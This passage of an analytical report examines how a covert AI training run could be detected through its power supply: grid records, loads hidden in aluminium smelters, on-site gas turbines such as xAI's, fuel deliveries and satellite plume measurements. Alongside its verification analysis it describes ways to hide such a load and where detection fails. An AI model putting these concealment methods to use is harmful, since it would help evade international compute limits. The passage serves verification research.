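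The September figure corresponds to about 30 billion billion calculations a second. An efficient mining machine of the time used about 30 joules per trillion calculations, so the total load was probably at least 900 megawatts. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) cites an estimate by the mining company Luxor that puts China's share at 14.05% of a much larger total, or nearly five times the computing power China had in September 2021. Even on machines twice as efficient, that much computing would take about 2,200 megawatts, still well under 1% of the country's electricity use.

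It is hard to tell how much of this mining the authorities missed and how much they tolerated. In a news report carried by GulfBase (2025), a miner in Xinjiang says that the province has more electricity than it can send elsewhere and that new mining projects are under construction. A source at a mining-machine manufacturer says that some indebted local governments had built too many data centres and had power and computing capacity to spare. It therefore seems likely that local officials tolerated mining in at least some places. A national government that sincerely wanted to enforce a cap on AI training could face the same problem, since officials in a province with surplus power and empty data centres would have little reason to search their own records.

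Outsiders would also find covert training harder to measure than covert mining, because a training run doesn't connect to a shared service that records where its users appear to be. Researchers can estimate China's share of Bitcoin mining only because miners do connect to such services, called pools. TheEnergyMag points out that even with pool data, nobody can say publicly where in China the mining takes place.

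The comparison is limited because much of the mining was spread over small sites and some used off-grid electricity. A single training site of 50 or 100 megawatts would be much easier for the local utility to notice.

### A foreign verifier without utility data

In the 1950s, the CIA wanted to know how much material for nuclear weapons the Soviet Union was producing in the Urals. The output of a plant that makes this material is proportional to the power it uses. The Soviet government kept the region's grid secret and censored every article about it, so the CIA had to estimate power use without meter readings.

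*The Decryption of a Picture*, by Lowenhaupt, describes how his CIA colleague Charles Reeves got around Soviet censorship. In August 1958 Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of power in the Boston area, came across a photograph of the Urals grid's control room in a Soviet magazine. A board on the wall showed the power stations, substations and transmission lines. The censors had taped over the names and meters but left the diagram visible.

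Reeves recognised one hydroelectric station from the arrangement of its lines, which he had seen in a Soviet trade journal, and worked outwards from there. He checked his reading of the board against 103 references in newspapers and technical journals, reports from visiting delegations and returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken from balloons. One Soviet book mentioned a 102-mile line from a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached not Sverdlovsk but Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant.

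By April 1959 he had estimated the power supply of the enrichment plant at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%, and that of the plutonium site at Kyshtym at 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30%. Three months later an American U-2 spy plane photographed the enrichment plant, and analysts concluded that his estimate for it was only about 10% too high. Clouds hid Kyshtym, so the flight could not confirm the second estimate.

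Reeves's achievement is less encouraging for a verifier looking for a covert training run. He was mostly measuring the power supplied to sites that the CIA already knew about or suspected, and it took him about eight months. His 10% error at the enrichment plant was about 100 megawatts, as much as the entire load of a large covert site.

Another approach is to estimate how much electricity a region generates and subtract what its known customers use. The CIA's economists were attempting this in the Urals while Reeves worked on the photograph. But a small error in a large total can exceed the load in question. A later CIA study, which drew on aerial and satellite photographs, estimated the generating capacity of the Urals at 6,500 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site would be 0.15% of that. If generation and ordinary consumption were both about 6,500 megawatts, and a verifier knew each to within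 5% with independent errors, the difference between them would be uncertain by about 460 megawatts.

Satellite images can help a verifier monitor power stations, but they show a station's capacity more clearly than its output. Vapour above a cooling tower shows that the station is running but gives only a rough idea of how many megawatts it is producing. At a 1,000-megawatt station, an estimate of output would have to be accurate to within 1% to reveal an extra load of 10 megawatts, and to within 10% to reveal 100. A verifier shouldn't expect to find a covert run this way unless it has tested its method at similar stations and achieved errors that small. Detection is harder on a shared grid, because several stations may each raise their output slightly to supply one new customer.

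The grid connection is a more promising clue. Reeves picked out the atomic sites on the board partly because they had large substations that no city needed. The CIA did not know the purpose of one of them, a closed complex near Nizhnyaya Tura that apparently used up to 100 megawatts. It turned out to make and store nuclear weapons. A training site of that size would also need a substation and high-voltage lines, which a satellite can photograph, and the verifier could then ask what they supply. A 3-megawatt site might need neither, because it could draw its power from an existing feeder.

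## Power diverted from factories and smelters

A large factory already has a substation and high-voltage lines with a known purpose. It could become a host site, meaning an electricity user whose meter also covers a smaller, covert load. The operator of the training run then needs no new grid connection or utility account.

### Why an existing connection saves time

A new customer that wants 100 megawatts usually has to wait while the utility studies the request and builds the equipment. A factory that uses that much already has the equipment and a contract for the power. Some factories also have a captive power plant, which they own and run mainly for themselves. Chinese aluminium smelters have long relied on such plants. Wood Mackenzie's *Carbon neutrality goal forces Chinese aluminium smelters away from captive coal power* reports that over 80% of their capacity runs on coal power, though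 the figure is several years old and may include power from the grid.

AI developers have taken over whole industrial sites to get their power connections. In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a utility had just finished one of the country's largest substations for Foxconn when the Taiwanese manufacturer abandoned its plan for a giant screen factory. Microsoft then took over the site, The Information reports. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, land clearing began in July 2023 and the first building went into operation in April 2026, with 369 megawatts for computing equipment. That took 33 months even with a substation already in place, and Microsoft (2026) says that nearly 10,000 construction workers contributed to the project. The Foxconn substation was also not enough. Urban Milwaukee's *State Can't Regulate We Energies $100 Million Project for Microsoft* describes a state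 filing for a second one, covering 26 acres, to help supply at least 752 megawatts.

The aluminium smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, stopped production in 2022 but kept its 482-megawatt grid connection, according to AlCircle's *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role*. In February 2026 the Bitcoin miner TeraWulf (2026) announced that it had bought the site, including its transmission lines and a live substation. The AI developer Anthropic signed a 20-year lease there in July for about 401 megawatts of computing equipment. The first part should start up in the second half of 2027 and the rest in early 2028, according to 钛媒体's *TeraWulf与Anthropic签署20年AI数据中心租约，合同收入约190亿美元*. On that schedule, computing will start at least 17 months after the purchase.

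Since 2018, Bitcoin miners have used part of Massena East, a smelter in New York that Alcoa closed in 2014. In October 2026 Alcoa agreed to sell part of the site to an unnamed data-centre company for up to $315 million. 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, puts the site's existing supply at up to 435 megawatts and the planned data centre at up to 635. The state's governor had imposed a moratorium on data centres in July, which froze the project despite its power connection, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026). Alcoa has been trying to sell ten former American smelter sites in all, as Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026) reports.

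Data centres can also pay more for electricity than smelters can. 凤凰网 cites an estimate by the American policy group SAFE that a new US smelter needs power at about $40 per megawatt-hour to compete, while a data centre can still operate at about $115. A smelter owner could therefore earn more by supplying power to chips than by making aluminium, so a covert operator might easily find one who was interested.

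These projects show how useful the connections are, but they are poor models for a covert run. The factories had closed or had never opened, so no industrial production could explain the power use. A covert site would need a factory that still appeared to be operating.

### How many factories are large enough

Parshall estimates how many American sites could serve as hosts. The estimate assumes that a host must draw, on average, at least five times as much power as the load it hides, because the increase would be noticeable at a smaller host. It excludes data centres and cryptocurrency mines, whose operators would have to declare them under an agreement.

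| Covert site | Its load | Smallest host | Possible hosts in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | 32 MW | 160 MW | About 50 |
| 2,048 H100s | 3.3 MW | 16 MW | Fewer than 1,000 |
| 16 H100s | 26 kW | 128 kW | About 235,000 |

The fifty or so largest hosts are refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, metal smelters, chlorine plants and semiconductor factories. About half generate their own power. Parshall built this estimate from named facilities, industry totals and records of on-site generation. Parshall's inspection figures imply about 690 hosts for 2,048 chips, but that number is less certain because it comes mostly from a model that combines the number of employees at each factory with the electricity its industry uses per employee.

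A country with more heavy industry has more sites that could host a covert training run. A smelter that draws the minimum of 160 megawatts makes about 100,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, at a typical 14 megawatt-hours per tonne. The United States has only four aluminium smelters left, according to S&P Global. China's capacity ceiling is about 45 million tonnes a year, according to the market estimate in Fastmarkets' *China accelerating green power aluminium development*. That is equivalent to 90 smelters of 500,000 tonnes each, five times the minimum size, without counting any other Chinese industry. A verifier could keep a file on each of fifty American sites, but doing the same in China would take far more work.

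### Testing the five-times assumption

Parshall tested the assumed five-to-one ratio with about the simplest possible screen, which flags a meter if its monthly energy use rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. Parshall added a constant load to past readings from 804 meters and looked at hosts that drew one to five times as much as the added load, so their use should have risen by 20 to 100%. When the results were weighted to match the mix of American customers, the screen still missed 17 to 26% of the loads. In some groups of hosts that drew three to five times the added load, it missed 55 to 75%. A fall in the host's own use or a seasonal swing can hide the increase.

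Some factories below the five-times threshold could therefore host a covert training run, and accounting for them roughly doubles the number of random inspections a verifier would need. A better screen might also detect loads that the rule treats as undetectable.

With no load added, the screen flagged 17 of the 804 meters, or about 2%. The same rate among 690 large hosts would produce about 15 false alarms, few enough to investigate. Parshall also tried flagging a meter only if its load also became steadier, which reduced the 17 false alarms to 4 but missed 46 to 69% of the covert loads that the simpler screen had caught. This extra test would be even less useful at a smelter, whose own load hardly changes from hour to hour. Only six of the meters were industrial, so these rates are at best a rough guide for heavy industry.

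A more basic weakness is that the rule assumes the host's total power use goes up. If the factory cuts its own use by as much as the chips add, the total stays the same and the screen has nothing to detect, however large the chips' load is relative to the factory's. A smelter that shut down half its production could power a covert site that draws as much as the half still running, though the lost metal output might limit the site's size. Parshall makes a similar point about a factory with its own power plant, which could free 32 megawatts by cutting production or its sales to the grid by 20%. The cut would appear in production statistics and emissions reports, or in the grid operator's record of what the factory sells.

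### What 100 megawatts costs an aluminium smelter

Aluminium is a useful test case because a smelter's output depends directly on its electricity. The smelter separates the metal from alumina, a powder refined from ore, by passing a strong current through cells of molten material. At 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, the 876,000 megawatt-hours that a 100-megawatt site uses in a year would have made about 62,600 tonnes.

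A smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 megawatts, so the covert site would take an eighth of its power. Plants of this size are fairly common in China. Argus Media's *China's Wanji to build aluminium capacity replacement* (2025) describes a 580,000-tonne plant in Luoyang. The lost output would be only 0.14% of China's 45-million-tonne ceiling, far too little to notice in national statistics.

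A single run may also be too short to change annual figures much. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s takes about 112 gigawatt-hours, enough to make about 8,000 tonnes of aluminium. If the run drew 100 megawatts from the smelter's supply, output would be an eighth lower for 47 days but only 1.6% lower for the year. A run at the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would reduce output by 80 tonnes, which the smelter makes in less than an hour and a half.

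The table compares the evidence if the site runs for a full year.

| Evidence | The smelter cuts production | The smelter keeps producing |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium output | Falls from 500,000 to about 437,000 tonnes | No change |
| Alumina deliveries | Fall by about 120,000 tonnes | No change |
| Satellite view of the smelting | Possibly less activity, but still a working plant | No change |
| Total load | Stays at about 800 MW | Rises to about 900 MW |
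| Electricity per tonne, from the site's totals | 16.0 MWh | 15.8 MWh |

### If the smelter cuts production

A smelter can publish a false output figure, but its alumina purchases and metal sales would not match it. Making a tonne of aluminium takes nearly two tonnes of alumina, so alumina deliveries would fall from about 2,600 tonnes a day to 2,300. A plant that claimed full production would have to account for the missing purchases and sales, and its suppliers and customers keep their own records.

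Commodity analysts already watch for changes like this. CME Group's *Primary Aluminium Production in China and the COVID-19 Effect* describes how the consultancy CM Group monitored 18 Chinese smelters that readily change their output, with a combined capacity of 11 million tonnes a year, and tracked their alumina purchases. But cuts can also have ordinary causes. The same paper reports that low prices led Chinese smelters to idle 766,000 tonnes of annual capacity in March and April 2020, about twelve times the loss in the example. Governments sometimes force cuts too. *Global copper and nickel smelting rebounds in August, satellite data shows* mentions that the Chinese authorities rationed power to smelters during a heatwave.

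Lower output is therefore weak evidence by itself. It becomes much stronger if the smelter's electricity use has not fallen too, because a plant that cuts production to save money or power should draw less. In the example, electricity use per tonne would appear to rise by 14%. A Chinese regulator has a reason to compare output with electricity use because, as SMM's *Aluminium Capacity in China to Peak as Energy Consumption Ceilings Are Imminent* explains, China has limited the energy that smelters may use per tonne since January 2024. The comparison is useful only if inspectors can trust both figures.

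Satellites offer a check that the host does not control. The satellite-data company Earth-i sells traders, fund managers and miners daily readings on copper and nickel smelters. According to Earth-i's *Metals Smelting Insight*, the company's software learns what each plant looks like in visible and infrared images when it is operating, then classifies the plant as active or inactive and calculates how far its activity departs from the average. The copper index covers about 70% of the world's smelting capacity and 85% of China's. The method does not need the country's cooperation. In early 2026, Earth-i found that two copper smelters in Iran were still active despite the war there.

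The main drawback for a verifier is that these readings do not measure how much metal a smelter produces. A smelter that has lost an eighth of its production is still active, and Earth-i warns that a score of 50 on its activity index does not mean a plant is half active. According to Earth-i's *Savant FAQ*, the company also leaves more than 30 of the smelters it monitors out of its copper index because their layouts are too complicated for a reliable result. The smelter service covers only copper and nickel, although Earth-i's *Savant* lists aluminium among the aims of the original research project. At present, this kind of monitoring is better at detecting that a plant has closed than that it has partly cut production.

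An intelligence service with its own satellites and analysts could study a few suspect plants more closely. A partial precedent comes from steel in 2021, when reports conflicted about whether a Chinese cap on output was working. The analysis group TransitionZero estimated production partly from satellite images, according to S&P Global. The European Space Agency, which supported Earth-i's work, suggests in *Earth-i delivers global metals and minerals activity insights* that regulators could use Earth-i's data to check what industrial operators report.

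Closures and relocations deserve particular attention because they leave a large power connection with little to supply. The owner of the Luoyang smelter, for example, has proposed moving its capacity to a new plant in Xinjiang that would start production in December 2027. Once the old plant stops, its load should drop by about 900 megawatts. If the lines to the site still carried hundreds of megawatts, the verifier would have good reason to investigate.

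### If the smelter keeps producing

Commodity analysts can't detect the diversion if the smelter keeps producing, because it buys the same amount of alumina and sells the same amount of metal. Its cells also look the same from above. The only evidence is its electricity use and any cooling equipment the chips require.

In the example, the load rises by 12.5%, below the 20% threshold in Parshall's screen. The utility may notice anyway, because it has to supply another 100 megawatts. Microsoft's first 400 megawatts in Wisconsin equal about 7.5% of the local utility's maximum capacity, according to FOX6 News' *Microsoft in Wisconsin; new $4B investment in Mount Pleasant datacenter*. Another 100 megawatts would be nearly 2%, and a utility of that size would probably want to know why a customer's demand had jumped. But it might accept an ordinary explanation, such as a new production line.

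The host's connection also needs room for the extra load, and an old industrial site may have plenty. The Massena East smelter had a capacity of 84,000 tonnes a year when it closed. At the modern rate of 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, that output would take about 134 megawatts, less than a third of what the site's equipment can now supply. A verifier who knows how much power a working factory uses and how much its equipment can supply can calculate how much load it could add without a new substation.

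The rhythm of training's power draw could in principle reveal the chips inside a factory's total load. Parshall tested this on recordings from Caltech and a national laboratory, but the lines carried less than 6 megawatts, so the recordings provide little evidence of whether the signal would still be detectable at an 800-megawatt smelter.

If the factory has its own power plant, the extra electricity may never pass through the utility's meter. American power plants have to report their generation every month, but the factory itself supplies the figures. An independent check would have to rely on other evidence, such as the fuel the plant burns.

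A foreign intelligence service can therefore more easily find a host that cuts production, because some of the evidence appears in trade data and satellite images. To find one that keeps producing, the service would probably need the meter data or a source inside the plant. Inspectors can compare electricity, materials and output, so they have a chance of finding either kind of host if the covert load is a substantial share of the plant's total electricity use.

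A 10-megawatt site would draw only 1.25% of an 800-megawatt smelter's load. Even if the smelter cut production to free up that power, it would lose about 6,300 tonnes a year, which ordinary variation in output could easily hide. People at the plant would be more likely to notice the site. Parshall estimates that every 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year, so a site with 6,250 H100s would need a technician more than once a day.

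## Gas turbines, generators and the fuel they burn

An operator who cannot wait for a grid connection, and has no factory to share one with, can generate electricity on site. No utility meter records the load, so an energy balance or a search of customer records cannot reveal it. But the operator has to obtain generators and keep them supplied with fuel.

### The choice of generator

The table compares the main options, using typical engineering values for size and efficiency. The waits are approximate and reflect the queues that built up in 2025, when data-centre developers began ordering generators in bulk.

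| Equipment | Typical unit | Efficiency | Fuel for 100 MW, per day | Wait for new equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine paired with a steam turbine | Hundreds of MW | 50–57% | 14–16 million cubic feet of gas | About 3–7 years |
| Small gas turbine, sometimes on a trailer | 5–60 MW | 30–38% | 21–26 million cubic feet | About 1–3 years |
| Piston engine burning gas | 1–20 MW | 38–44% | 18–21 million cubic feet | About 1–2 years |
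| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW modules, installed in banks | 45–52% | 15–18 million cubic feet | Months, if the maker has stock |
| Diesel set | 2–3 MW | 35–41% | 145,000–170,000 US gallons | About 1–2 years |

Manufacturers' efficiency figures for gas equipment are usually about a tenth higher, because they leave out the heat that escapes in water vapour.

The largest turbines suit a covert run badly because they take years to arrive and one unit produces more power than most covert sites would need. Small turbines, many of them derived from jet engines, waste more fuel but can be rented or bought second-hand, which avoids the manufacturer's queue. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, so they are quiet and emit almost no nitrogen oxides, but they still need a gas supply. Diesel generators are the most ordinary option, since hospitals and data centres keep them as backup, but few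 run continuously for weeks.

Demand for new turbines is still high. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) cites about 140 gigawatts of new turbine capacity announced in the United States alone. Order books are therefore long, and a verifier might consult them.

### How xAI powered its data centres

The best-documented case of fast on-site generation is xAI's. The company publicised its data centres in Memphis but disclosed little about their power supply, so outsiders had to work out how many turbines it was running.

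In June 2024 the local chamber of commerce announced the first site, later called Colossus 1, and xAI soon began installing gas turbines there. Residents noticed the turbines before any official mentioned them, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal advocacy group. In August SELC asked the county health department for the site's permits, and the department had none. xAI applied in January 2025 to run 15 turbines.

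The true number became public only that April, when SELC released photographs taken from a chartered plane, which showed 35 turbines. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running. SELC commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera, and Gas Outlook reports that 33 of the 35 were giving off heat. After the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice in June that it intended to sue, xAI removed the unpermitted turbines. The county approved the remaining 15 in July.

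On 16 July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought the site of a former power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply Colossus 2. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that it brought in 18 trailer-mounted turbines that August. By April 2026 there were at least 27, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, according to the lawsuit described in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026).

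The next expansion was faster still. Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* reports that xAI added 19 turbines between 25 March and 2 May, according to Mississippi's environmental regulator. *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit* (Taft, 2026) reports that a spreadsheet sent to the regulator appears to put the capacity added since mid-March at more than 500 megawatts. That is five times the load of a large covert site, installed in about six weeks, whereas the Hawesville smelter conversion will take at least 17 months.

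The total reached 69 in July 2026. These machines are only somewhat mobile. The NAACP says that each weighs 200,000 pounds (about 90 tonnes) and is over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

xAI was much slower to obtain permanent equipment. It plans to replace the trailers with 41 turbines totalling 1.2 gigawatts, but supply-chain delays led it to ask the state for more time. In an order of 30 July, the regulator set a schedule for retiring all 69 temporary units and let 13 of them run beyond their original 12-month limit. The company had switched off 11 by the end of August, according to Bennett (2026), in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*. An operator with money can apparently get temporary turbines within weeks even when new ones are scarce.

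### The permit dispute

xAI could install the Southaven turbines so quickly partly because it did not wait for an air permit. In July 2025 the state regulator told the company that it needed none, because the turbines sat on trailers and each would stay less than a year. The regulator did not require notice when xAI added more, and in May 2026, when Rozier's news organisation asked whether there was any limit on their number, it replied that it was "evaluating the situation".

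The federal Environmental Protection Agency stated in January 2026 that even portable or temporary turbines need permits. The NAACP sued xAI in April under the Clean Air Act and asked in May for an order to shut the turbines down. The Justice Department asked a federal court to dismiss the case, and the court refused on 19 October, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Days later, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reported that the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department could end the suit.

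On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. Stan reports that she accepted that the state had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but ruled that this did not bind the court and that the plant is not a mobile source. The case continues. The permanent turbines have had an easier path. The state approved them in March, and its permit board upheld that decision after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. (xAI is now part of SpaceX.)

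A covert operator could not count on such tolerance from a government that enforces an AI cap. But if the government is violating the cap, the permit system would be no obstacle.

### Which evidence needed an open society

Most of what the public knows about these turbines came from methods that a closed state could block.

| Evidence | What it established | Available in a closed state? |
|---|---|---|
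| Residents' reports of turbines and noise | Generators were present or running | Only through a human source |
| Public records requests | No permits at Colossus 1; 46 turbines at Southaven | No |
| Photographs and thermal images from a chartered plane | 35 turbines at Colossus 1, 33 of them hot | No, because the state controls its airspace |
| Journalists' thermal drone footage | Turbines running at Southaven without a permit | No |
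| Court filings | 27 turbines at Southaven, later 57 | No |
| Commercial satellite photographs | 12 turbines at Colossus 1 in October 2025 | Yes |
| Satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide | A large source of exhaust at Southaven | Yes |

The drone footage is by the news organisation Floodlight and appears in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. The count of 57 turbines comes from the plaintiffs, according to *Musk’s xAI data center continues permitless gas expansion, NAACP says* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026).

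Even with all these methods, outsiders were slow to count the turbines correctly. They found out about the Colossus 1 turbines within about two months but took ten to learn how many there were. At Southaven, SELC dates the first public sign to November 2025, when neighbours complained about noise three months after the turbines arrived. But Mississippi Today (2026) reports that residents had already raised concerns about the noise over the summer. Its reporters could hear a constant hum near homes less than a mile away.

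The satellite count of 12 turbines comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Gas turbines are fairly easy to recognise in a photograph that shows half-metre details, because their exhaust stacks look like circles from above, with square air filters beside them, and the units stand in rows facing the same way. Backup diesel generators look like plain, pale containers. The study argues that a satellite could also have counted the 35 turbines, without a chartered plane.

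A photograph of this kind shows that a turbine is present, but usually not whether it is running. The study reasonably infers from the 12 turbines that xAI was keeping within its permit for 15. It also says xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but SELC found no permits in August 2024 and dates the application to January 2025. SELC's account is probably right, since it rests on the county's own reply. An analyst who compares an image with a permit file can reach the wrong conclusion if the file, or a summary of it, is wrong.

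The Federation of American Scientists also warns that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. The analyst at Memphis knew where to look, but a foreign intelligence service searching a whole country for a few unfamiliar turbines would have a much harder task.

### Exhaust plumes seen from space

Exhaust from gas turbines and generators could help reveal a covert training run's power supply. Burning fuel at high temperature produces nitrogen oxides, and satellites can measure one of them, nitrogen dioxide, from the sunlight it absorbs.

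The early results from Memphis were weak. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, working for TIME, found that average nitrogen dioxide levels were 3% higher after June 2024 than before, a change that weather or traffic could easily cause in a city. Peak levels around the site had risen by 79%, which is more suggestive, but a few days of high pollution can determine a peak.

The evidence from Southaven is much stronger. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* used TEMPO, an instrument that scans North America hourly in daylight. The study discarded cloudy scenes and those with little wind, rotated the rest so the wind always blew in the same direction, and averaged them over two weeks to make a plume from a fixed source stand out from the shifting background. The study detected the turbines' exhaust and estimated that units without catalytic exhaust treatment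 emitted about 0.93 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour.

*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) attributes a pollution hotspot that crosses the state line to the same turbines. It checks TEMPO's readings against those from TROPOMI, a European instrument that passes over once a day, in the early afternoon. In part of the analysis, it looks for peaks on a map without starting from a known source, which is closer to what a verifier would have to do than measuring a plant whose address is public.

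Southaven is unusually easy to detect, though. Its turbines produce more nitrogen oxides than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas, according to WPLN, and by May 2026 they had a capacity of roughly 1,000 megawatts. At the estimated rate, a 100-megawatt plant would emit about 2.2 tonnes a day, around a tenth as much as Southaven at full output. That might stand out in an empty desert but would be hard to separate from the exhaust of a nearby city or steelworks. Catalytic treatment, which many countries require, removes most of the nitrogen oxides, and fuel cells produce hardly any. A verifier therefore cannot treat a satellite map that shows no nitrogen oxide plume as evidence that nobody is generating power.

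A plume is also a poor measure of power output. When TEMPO's researchers tested their method on American power plants with monitors in their chimneys, it underestimated emissions by a factor of 1.78 on average. Emissions per kilowatt-hour vary too. The NAACP estimates in its lawsuit that the first 27 Southaven turbines could emit 1,700 tons a year. That works out at about 0.36 grams per kilowatt-hour at full output, well under half the satellite estimate.

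The method can work in a closed country, but less well. TEMPO does not cover Asia, but a South Korean instrument makes similar hourly measurements there. TROPOMI covers the whole world. The calibration would have to come from elsewhere, because a state hiding a training run would not supply trustworthy chimney readings. The two-week average is also a limit, because a 100-megawatt site could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under five days.

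### How much fuel 100 megawatts takes

A site that draws 100 megawatts uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, or about 8.2 billion British thermal units (Btu). A cubic foot of natural gas contains about 1,037 Btu. Small turbines that turn 34% of the gas's heat into electricity therefore burn about 23 million cubic feet a day to supply the site. The same calculation gives the figures for diesel and coal.

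| Fuel | Needed per day for 100 MW | Efficiency assumed | Equivalent | Share of US consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 23 million cubic feet | 34% | 2.3% of a pipeline that carries 1 billion cubic feet a day | 0.025% |
| Diesel | 170,000 US gallons | 35% | 19 tanker trucks | 0.1% |
| Coal | 1,200 tonnes | 33% | 11 railway wagons | 0.1% |

These efficiencies are realistic but not the best available. Good diesel generators would need about 145,000 gallons of fuel, or 16 truckloads, and a modern coal plant would need under 1,000 tonnes of coal. Fuel cells, or a large gas turbine paired with a steam turbine, would reduce the gas needed to about 15 million cubic feet.

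xAI's plans offer a check on the gas figure. The 41 permanent turbines could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. If nearly all of that is carbon dioxide from burning gas, the plant would burn about 270 million cubic feet a day for its 1,200 megawatts, or 23 million for every 100.

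The gas for a 100-megawatt site would have to come by pipeline or from a nearby gas field. Bringing it by road as a chilled liquid would take about 28 tankers a day. Diesel is easier to deliver, but the site would burn 170,000 gallons a day, which is what roughly 40 American filling stations sell. A large depot tank of 100,000 barrels would last the site 25 days. Coal is practical mainly at an existing power station, because a new one takes years to build.

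Under the earlier assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would burn about 1.1 billion cubic feet of gas, 7.9 million gallons of diesel (about 880 truckloads) or 56,000 tonnes of coal. With the newest servers and 8-bit arithmetic, it would need about a quarter as much fuel. A run at the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about nine truckloads of diesel even on H100s, so fuel monitoring is unlikely to catch it.

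### Who sees the fuel

The company that delivers the gas almost certainly notices a customer of this size. It meters the gas for billing, and 23 million cubic feet a day is more than the combined use of 100,000 average American homes that have gas. A new customer may also need its own branch pipeline. U.S. federal rules require interstate pipelines to publish the volumes scheduled at their delivery points each day, and traders use these figures to estimate how much gas individual power stations burn. Some pipelines that stay within one state do not have to publish such data, but their operators have it.

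A diesel supplier also knows how much it delivers, though an operator could buy from several so that each sees only part of the total. Tax authorities may have the combined figure, because many countries tax diesel or record exempt sales. Nineteen trucks a day would also be conspicuous to anyone living on the road.

Suppliers cannot tell from these records what the electricity is for. A gas company would see a new power plant as an ordinary customer in 2026 and, like a utility, would have no reason to report it unless the government asked. Inspectors would need to compare the list of large fuel users with the list of declared data centres and known factories, then ask what the rest were powering.

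A foreign intelligence service has far less information. National fuel statistics are useless even if they are accurate, because 23 million cubic feet of gas a day is about 0.055% of China's gas consumption, and 1,200 tonnes of coal a day is about 0.01% of its coal consumption. Customs records help only where the fuel or the generators cross a border. A country with its own gas fields can supply a site from domestic wells, and its state pipeline company will keep whatever records the state wants.

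Satellite images can still show how the fuel arrives. A new pipeline leaves a cleared strip, at least until vegetation grows back. Diesel needs storage tanks and a steady flow of trucks, and coal needs a stockpile and usually a railway siding. These signs are useful at a site that already interests the verifier, but all of them are common at ordinary industrial plants.

### Whether off-grid power defeats monitoring

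Koopmanschap and Barten think power monitoring is unlikely to detect an operator who wants to hide. They call concealment "relatively straightforward at any scale", because an operator can generate power off the grid. They add that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power may make off-grid generation look normal.

A site with no grid connection leaves nothing in utility records, whether it draws 100 kilowatts or a gigawatt. But utility records are only one of the detection methods Koopmanschap and Barten assess, and they describe concealing a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult.

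Off-grid power avoids the record an electricity meter would keep, but it creates several other kinds of evidence. A turbine that is 34% efficient burns about 290 megawatts' worth of fuel to produce 100 megawatts of electricity, and the other 190 megawatts leave mostly as hot exhaust. Since the chips turn the electricity into heat too, the whole site gives off nearly three times as much heat as it would on grid power. It also makes noise, needs a fuel supply and usually emits nitrogen oxides.

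Whether off-grid power helps an operator hide depends on who is looking. If a private company is hiding from its own government, off-grid power keeps the site out of electricity records, but the site still appears in the fuel supplier's records and probably brings the company into conflict with air regulators and neighbours. A government that checks only electricity would miss the site, so a domestic verifier should collect fuel data too.

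A state hiding from a foreign intelligence service gains much less from generating power on site, because it already controls the meter readings. It avoids building a substation and power lines that a satellite could photograph, but it has to install a small power station instead. A 100-megawatt station would need about six turbines of the average size in xAI's first group at Southaven, plus spares and a gas supply, and would continuously emit hot exhaust. Such a state might do better to stay on its own grid, or to use a factory whose existing power plant would account for the fuel and exhaust.

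Smaller sites are harder to detect by their power supply. A 10-megawatt site needs one small turbine or about five diesel sets, and roughly two tankers of diesel a day, much like many mines, ports and factories. A 3-megawatt site needs only one tanker every two days, and its exhaust is far too faint for the satellite methods that worked at Southaven. The fuel supplier's accounts are probably the best remaining record of the power supply at a site that small, and only inspectors with legal access are likely to see them.

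## Heat and cooling equipment in satellite images

Nearly all the electricity a covert site uses becomes heat, whatever the power source, so a 100-megawatt site must shed about 100 megawatts of heat for as long as it runs. A satellite might detect the heat itself or the cooling equipment, and the equipment is usually easier to see.

### Where 100 megawatts of heat goes

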